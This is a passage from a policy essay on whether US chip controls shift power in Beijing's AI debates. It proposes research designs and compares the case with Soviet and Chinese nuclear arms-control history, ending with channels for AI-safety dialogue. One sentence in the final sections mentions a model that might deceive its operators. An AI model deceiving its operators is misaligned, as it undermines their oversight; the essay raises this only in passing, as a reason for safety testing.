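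Nigmatulina (2021) found that sanctions imposed after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 had a positive effect on the Russian firms they targeted, because the government subsidised them. The government seems to have seen these firms as more deserving because they had been sanctioned. Something similar may have happened to SMIC or Huawei, but Russia's economy in 2014 depended much more than China's on oil and on a small circle of businessmen, so the result may not apply to China.

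Researchers could run the same test on China by comparing government grants to firms on the US Entity List with grants to similar firms not on it, before and after each firm was added. Companies traded on Chinese stock exchanges disclose these grants. The comparison is difficult because Washington tends to add companies that Beijing already favours. Researchers cannot answer the question from the growth of the Big Fund after 2018, because no equivalent fund exists for an industry without sanctions.

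Procurement is worth studying in the same way, since Chinese public bodies publish many of their tenders. If state offices replaced American hardware faster in the product lines that Washington restricted than in others, that would be evidence that the restrictions had an effect. It would not show whether planners or security officials were responsible, since both favor replacing American hardware.

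### Size and influence

Companies in the self-reliance camp have grown, but the company studies don't establish that the camp has become more powerful, because large Chinese companies often have little political power. Alibaba was one of the country's biggest firms when regulators fined it in 2021, and it could not stop officials from blocking its Nvidia orders in 2025. A chipmaker that depends on subsidies may have to do what the planners tell it, in which case its growth reflects the planners' power rather than its own.

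Planners may also have gained influence before the industry grew. If they had already won the argument for domestic chips in 2014, they would have directed money and customers to chipmakers, and the industry would have grown as a result. Its size today would then not indicate whether US pressure later helped the planners.

Opinion studies have a similar gap. They measure attitudes, but a study has to measure who makes decisions to show a shift in power. If every official in Beijing became more suspicious of the United States at once, policy would probably harden without any agency gaining power over another.

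### How to measure a shift in power

In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) used records of 2,685 discussions between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 to estimate how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was. The more hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose conflict, even after allowing for his own views. Comparable records on Chinese AI policy would let a researcher test whether hawks took up more of the discussion after each US measure, but those records are secret and will probably stay so for decades.

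Published regulations are a cruder substitute, but they are available now. A researcher could collect every national rule on technology since about 2013 and record which agencies signed it and in what order, as a rough measure of their influence. The next step would be to compare fields that Washington restricted with fields where China also wants independence but Washington imposed few restrictions. Seeds might belong in the second group, since the 2025 security white paper lists them next to high-end chips.

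Suppose, with invented numbers, that security bodies signed 10% of the rules in both groups before 2018. Afterwards they sign 30% in the restricted fields and 25% in the others. The estimated effect of US pressure is

(30 − 10) − (25 − 10) = 5 percentage points.

Someone who looked only at chips and AI would attribute the whole 20-point rise to Washington, even though the rise was 15 points in fields that Washington had left alone. The same calculation for the NDRC and MIIT would test whether planners and industrial officials gained.

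The estimate could be wrong in either direction. AI worries security officials for reasons that don't apply to seeds, which would make the US effect look too large. If Beijing tightened control over seeds because it had seen what happened to chips, the effect would look too small. The MSS, China's intelligence service, rarely signs regulations, so the study would miss much of what it does. Adding data on appointments and on which experts state media report meeting senior leaders would help a little, as would checking whether the pattern reversed after Washington relaxed its rules in July and December 2025.

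An experiment might work better for the scientists. Researchers could recruit Chinese AI specialists, remind a random half of them about recent US controls, and ask everyone about a proposed safety project with an American laboratory. The most useful question would be whether they expect their institution to approve the project, because the answer reflects who has authority over them as well as what they think of Americans.

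Honest answers could get respondents into trouble, but a list experiment offers some protection. One group receives four harmless statements and another receives the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "my institution has discouraged me from working with Americans". People report only how many statements are true of them. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30% of the second group have probably been discouraged in this way, but nobody can tell which people they are. To test the effect of the reminder, researchers would have to make this comparison both among people who had read it and among people who had not, so they would need many specialists. They would probably also need a Chinese partner willing to ask the question.

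## Comparisons with Soviet and Chinese arms control

Outsiders can't read the records of Beijing's arguments about AI, but they know much more about earlier Soviet and Chinese arguments over nuclear weapons. After 1991, researchers could search Soviet archives and interview the scientists who had advised Mikhail Gorbachev. Chinese nuclear experts have talked to foreign colleagues since the 1980s. In both countries, scientists with foreign contacts argued for restraint while other officials wanted more weapons, sometimes when relations with Washington were very bad.

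### Soviet scientists and missile defence

Jack Snyder's *International Leverage on Soviet Domestic Change* came out in October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall fell. It draws on a century of great-power politics and on Soviet history to argue that the West could help Gorbachev's reforms succeed. Most Western commentators shared Snyder's belief that successful reforms would make the West safer, but thought the West could do nothing to help. If Snyder was right, a foreign government can strengthen or weaken reformers in a closed system.

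Later events don't settle the matter. Western leaders signed arms treaties with Gorbachev but gave him little of the money he wanted in July 1991, and hardliners tried to overthrow him a month later. But the hardliners acted mainly to stop him from signing a treaty that would have given power to the Soviet republics, a dispute that had little to do with the West.

In *Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista (1999) studied the people through whom foreign influence could work, mainly scientists and doctors in networks that crossed the two blocs, such as the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. Using Russian archives and interviews, he concluded that they sometimes played a crucial part in persuading Soviet leaders to respond moderately instead of following the hard line, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. The closed system made it hard for them to reach a leader,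 but once he agreed with them, few people could block him.

Their best-known argument concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Ronald Reagan's March 1983 plan for a partly space-based defence against nuclear missiles. Yevgeny Velikhov, who ran the Soviet fusion energy programme, set up a committee within the Soviet Academy of Sciences to work with American scientists. His deputy, Roald Sagdeev, led several studies of how Moscow should respond to SDI. According to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, the studies recommended against building a Soviet copy because countermeasures could neutralise an American system much more cheaply.

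Soviet scientists kept their foreign contacts through one of the worst periods of the Cold War. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and in November Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on missiles in Europe. Velikhov and three colleagues still testified in December at a US Senate forum on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the planet. The following June he published a critique of space weapons in the Washington Post, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The Kremlin had its own reason to approve, since he was criticising an American weapon in an American newspaper, so his freedom to travel is weak evidence that Soviet leaders were taking his advice.

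Soviet leaders took some of their scientists' advice on the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). The Soviet Union never built a full copy of SDI, though in May 1987 it launched a test version of a laser battle station, which failed to reach orbit. But Soviet diplomats kept linking other arms agreements to SDI against the scientists' advice, according to an article in Physics Today. A deal on deep nuclear cuts failed at Reykjavik in October 1986 because Gorbachev wanted limits on SDI. In February 1987 he dropped this condition for medium-range missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them that December.

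The scientists' influence is clearer in Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests. He announced it in the summer of 1985, a few months after taking office, and invited Washington to join. Velikhov then arranged for American scientists from a private environmental group to set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, to show that each country could detect the other's tests. The Soviet military had spent decades keeping foreigners away from such places. But Washington went on testing, and Moscow resumed its own tests in February 1987, after nearly 19 months. Gorbachev's scientists had persuaded him to make the offer, but they could not get Washington to respond in a way that would have helped him defend it at home.

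Evangelista also studied Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts, which ran into a similar problem. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that he would reduce the armed forces by 1.2 million people, but he suspended the cuts in July 1961, citing John F. Kennedy's larger defence budget. Khrushchev had helped to provoke that American pressure by threatening the Western position in Berlin, so the case is not a clear example of outside pressure defeating a moderate policy.

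Many observers think these networks had negligible influence and that Reagan's toughness ended the Cold War. Herbert Abrams (2001), reviewing Evangelista's book, calls this conservative mythology. He was hardly neutral, since he had helped lead the physicians' movement against nuclear war.

### Soviet economic decline

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, give the scientists less credit for their success. They argue that the Soviet Union pulled back because it could no longer afford the rivalry, and that the new ideas in Moscow came largely from this decline. On this view, a leader who has to cut spending will look for advisers who can justify the cuts.

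Soviet economic growth had been slowing since 1960, and it fell by half between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before Gorbachev took power, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster. Brooks and Wohlforth compare this with Britain, which lagged Germany by 0.8 points a year between 1893 and 1913. Over that period the German economy grew by 90% and the British economy by 56%, a gap large enough for Britain to change its foreign policy. The Soviet Union also started out much poorer than the United States. Even on a CIA estimate that many economists consider too generous, its economy never exceeded 57% of the size of the American one.

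The Soviet Union was also badly placed to keep up with changes in the structure of global production. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that these changes gave Moscow a reason to open up to the West as well as to spend less on competing with it.

If economic decline caused the change, there should be signs of that change before Gorbachev. Marc Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* recounts evidence of them. Moscow had already capped the growth of military spending, and in 1980–81 Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues privately gave up the doctrine of using force to keep allied countries communist. Wohlforth attributes their reluctance to invade Poland in those years to the cost.

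Robert English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objects that Brooks and Wohlforth understate the influence of the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev. Their reply, *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, depends on whether Soviet hardliners had a workable alternative to pulling back. If they did, somebody had to persuade Gorbachev not to take it; otherwise, he might have done much the same with different advisers.

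The advice on SDI fits both accounts, because the scientists recommended the cheap option. The test halt fits Evangelista's account better, because stopping tests saved little money and letting Americans set up instruments in Kazakhstan saved none. Economic decline probably explains why Moscow wanted a calmer relationship, and the scientists help explain how it pursued one.

The Soviet Union is a poor guide to how China will respond to US chip controls. Brooks and Wohlforth's account suggests that a rival may become more moderate if it falls far enough behind, even if pressure annoys it at first, which would weaken the case against the controls. But China is at the centre of global manufacturing, and its economy is larger than the American one after adjusting for prices. Chip controls hurt one industry rather than the whole economy. Chinese leaders also expect to catch up, according to Tong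 Zhao's *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment study. They think Washington will accept China once it is strong enough, which gives them a reason to speed up. When they concluded from ChatGPT that China was behind in AI, they loosened regulation and made no concessions to the United States.

### How China acquired arms-control experts

China had few arms control specialists when it joined the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1980. It had refused to sign the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests and had long denounced arms control as a way for the superpowers to keep others weak. Once Chinese diplomats had to negotiate, they needed people who could explain how to verify a test ban or count warheads. Most of those people worked in the nuclear weapons laboratories. From 1988 a group of them met regularly with a committee of the US National Academy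 of Sciences, and in 1997 the foreign ministry opened an arms control department.

The older weapons scientists already had direct access to China's leaders. According to Zhao, many of them also met Western counterparts during the reform era, which is partly why many senior scientists came to favour restraint and arms control. Their advice suited Deng Xiaoping, who wanted the economy to come before the military. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996.

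Alastair Iain Johnston asked in *Learning Versus Adaptation* (1996) whether Chinese officials had changed their minds about arms control or only their tactics. He would call it learning if they had come to believe that limits on weapons could make China safer, and adaptation if they still distrusted such limits but had found that refusing them harmed China's interests. Johnston found more evidence of adaptation, although the growing group of experts with foreign contacts might lead officials to learn later.

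The experts' jobs are more secure if the leaders have learned, because the leaders will then still want their advice when circumstances change. Leaders who have only adapted may lose interest as soon as restraint stops benefiting them. In another 1996 article, *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, Johnston judged that China could already double or triple its nuclear forces. He expected its choice to depend mainly on military doctrine, money and technology, China's commitment to arms-control agreements, and American decisions, and he did not list a new leader with different views among these factors.

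Evan Medeiros argues in *Reluctant Restraint* that American diplomacy played a significant and lasting role in China's gradual decision to restrict sales of nuclear and missile technology. He says the United States used both incentives and penalties, and helped a community of Chinese specialists develop. The two governments had begun discussing arms control in the early 1980s, according to his *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (2001), so Chinese officials needed people who could prepare for those talks.

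The penalties worked best when Beijing knew how to end them. In 1991 Washington imposed sanctions over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan, which also stopped American companies from launching satellites on Chinese rockets. Washington lifted them the next year, after Beijing promised to follow international guidelines on missile exports. It imposed sanctions again in 1993 and lifted them in 1994 after another promise. In 1997 Beijing agreed to begin no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and Washington then put into effect an agreement that let American companies sell nuclear reactors to China. Chinese officials who supported these promises could point to the contracts that came with them.

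Other American actions had the opposite effect. China left talks on arms sales to the Middle East after Washington sold fighter aircraft to Taiwan in 1992, and it suspended arms-control talks after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Medeiros calls a chapter on US missile defence "Negative feedback". Advocates of arms control could do little about these actions, since no Chinese promise on missile exports would have persuaded Washington to give up missile defence.

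### How the nuclear experts lost influence

China has since built more than 300 new silos for long-range missiles. Many of its nuclear experts did not expect this and still don't understand the military reason for it, according to Zhao, who used to work in Beijing. Some learned about the silos from foreign researchers. Other Chinese security specialists dismissed the discovery as Western disinformation, and state media said the silos were windmills.

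Around 2016, moderate experts held a limited debate about whether China should expand its nuclear forces, but Xi's personal interest in a stronger arsenal made it irrelevant. Some senior civilian experts later questioned spending so much on silos. They worried about the effect on stability, especially if each missile carried several warheads, but they went quiet after the military prevailed.

Zhao gives two reasons for the experts' loss of influence. Xi demands absolute loyalty, so experts have a strong incentive to repeat his views and officials try to exceed what they think he wants. Growing secrecy has also cut many experts off from information and internal discussions. Academics now wait longer for official approval to meet foreigners, even online, and some know less about China's forces than their foreign counterparts do.

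American hostility contributed to the secrecy. Zhao says that Beijing tightened its rules because it felt an existential threat, and he includes US export controls among the things that increased its fear. This resembles the third part of the claim about AI, that US pressure weakens people who favour cooperation. But he thinks that changes inside China have had "more significant influence than external changes" on its nuclear policy, and the dates support him. Xi told the missile force to become more powerful in December 2012, and the 2016 debate lost its relevance before the trade war began. Xi issued a decree on military secrecy in 2020, when relations were much worse. American pressure may therefore have worsened the experts' decline, but it did not start it.

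Zhao also thinks Xi brought about some of the hostility he had predicted. Xi expected Washington to resist China's rise. His repression at home and assertiveness abroad then alarmed Western governments, whose reaction convinced him he had been right. An analyst who sees only that reaction and the silencing of experts could easily mistake the reaction for the cause of the cycle rather than part of it.

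Earlier American moves had not had this effect. China did not greatly expand its arsenal after Reagan announced SDI in 1983, or after George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. This was partly because China was much poorer then, but the moderates also had leaders who wanted a small force.

Nicola Leveringhaus (2025) independently found that the experts' role had diminished. The reason is harder to establish because the system is so secretive. Ashley Tellis, an American strategist, believes Beijing has thought its nuclear policy through carefully, a view Zhao disputes in APLN's *What Are China's Nuclear Weapons For?*. If Tellis is right, Xi may have heard the moderates' case and rejected it. But the experts' surprise at the silos suggests that many of them never had a chance to make that case.

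### A leader who wants the advice

| Episode | American pressure | What the leader wanted | What Washington offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet troop cuts, 1960–61 | Larger defence budget | Khrushchev wanted a smaller army | Nothing | He suspended the cuts |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | Continued US tests and SDI | Gorbachev wanted to slow the arms race | No matching halt | The halt ended after 19 months |
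| Chinese missile and nuclear exports, 1990s | Sanctions | Deng and Jiang Zemin put the economy first | Satellite launches, reactors | China restricted its exports |
| Chinese nuclear buildup since 2012 | Growing rivalry | Xi wanted a stronger force | Talks on nuclear risk | Moderate experts lost influence |

Scientists got furthest when a leader already had his own reason to want what they recommended. Evidence other than the policies themselves shows what each leader wanted, so this claim is not circular. Gorbachev was calling for faster economic growth before he took office, Deng had put the economy first since the late 1970s, and Xi asked for a more powerful missile force within weeks of becoming Party leader.

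Xi's views on AI are more favourable to the scientists than his views on missiles. He wants China to lead in AI, but he has also asked for safe, controllable AI since 2018. Scientists who warn about losing control of AI are therefore repeating something Xi has said, but they contradict him if they propose slowing down or accepting limits that might leave China behind the United States. If AI policy works like nuclear policy, the scientists can keep speaking about danger in general and still lose every argument in which safety would require China to give something up.

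US pressure could make that worse by convincing Xi that China cannot risk any delay. The scientists would then lose influence even if nobody silenced them.

### Protected channels when companies hold the expertise

Velikhov could talk to Americans at the end of 1983 because an official committee backed him. The Chinese weapons scientists who met the US National Academy also had their government's approval. Official backing lets experts keep meeting foreigners without looking disloyal, but a government can withdraw it, as Beijing's approval rules for nuclear experts show.

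Some Chinese AI scientists have comparable channels, such as the dialogues that Tsinghua University hosts. But the nuclear scientists worked for the state, so their governments could send people who knew the weapons. In AI, much of the equivalent knowledge belongs to companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A professor can explain how a model might deceive its operators but may not know what a company recently saw in an unreleased model. The engineers who do know must keep secrets from Chinese competitors as well as Americans, and many now need permission to travel.

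Companies also have more to lose from their advice. Velikhov's committee had no product to lose by recommending against copying SDI. A founder who tells Chinese leaders that new models should wait for safety tests may delay his own sales. He might support the tests if his competitors had to pass them too, which would make companies useful allies for the scientists.

AI needs protected channels less than nuclear arms control did in one respect, because many Chinese companies publish their models' weights. A researcher in London can test these models without meeting the people who made them. Foreigners had no such access to Soviet warheads. But published weights do not help outsiders test unreleased models, or learn what a company would do if one of them behaved dangerously.

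### Pressure with a visible reward

Washington has rarely offered Beijing the kind of exchange that worked in the 1990s. When Trump allowed H200 sales to China, he asked for nothing on safety in return, so Chinese scientists could not claim that cooperation on AI risk had secured access to the chips. The clearest recent reward for safety work was the prospect of a seat in the international network of safety institutes, which helped the scientists get their national association.

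Access to American chips would also be a weaker reward than satellite launches were. China's rocket makers wanted American customers, and no rival group in Beijing stood to gain from turning those customers away. Chinese chipmakers, however, benefit when American chips are kept out, and Chinese officials have already refused chips that Washington was willing to sell. An offer would be more attractive while Chinese developers are short of computing power, as they were in the summer of 2026.

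The Chinese companies that sold missiles and nuclear equipment in the 1990s were state-owned, so Beijing could order them to stop, though it took years to get them to comply. To keep a promise on AI safety, Beijing would need rules for private companies and people able to check their models. Washington would have to check as well. In the missile case, it imposed sanctions again when it thought Beijing had broken its promises. It could learn about missile shipments from satellites and intercepted messages, but a skipped safety test leaves much less evidence for a foreign government to find.
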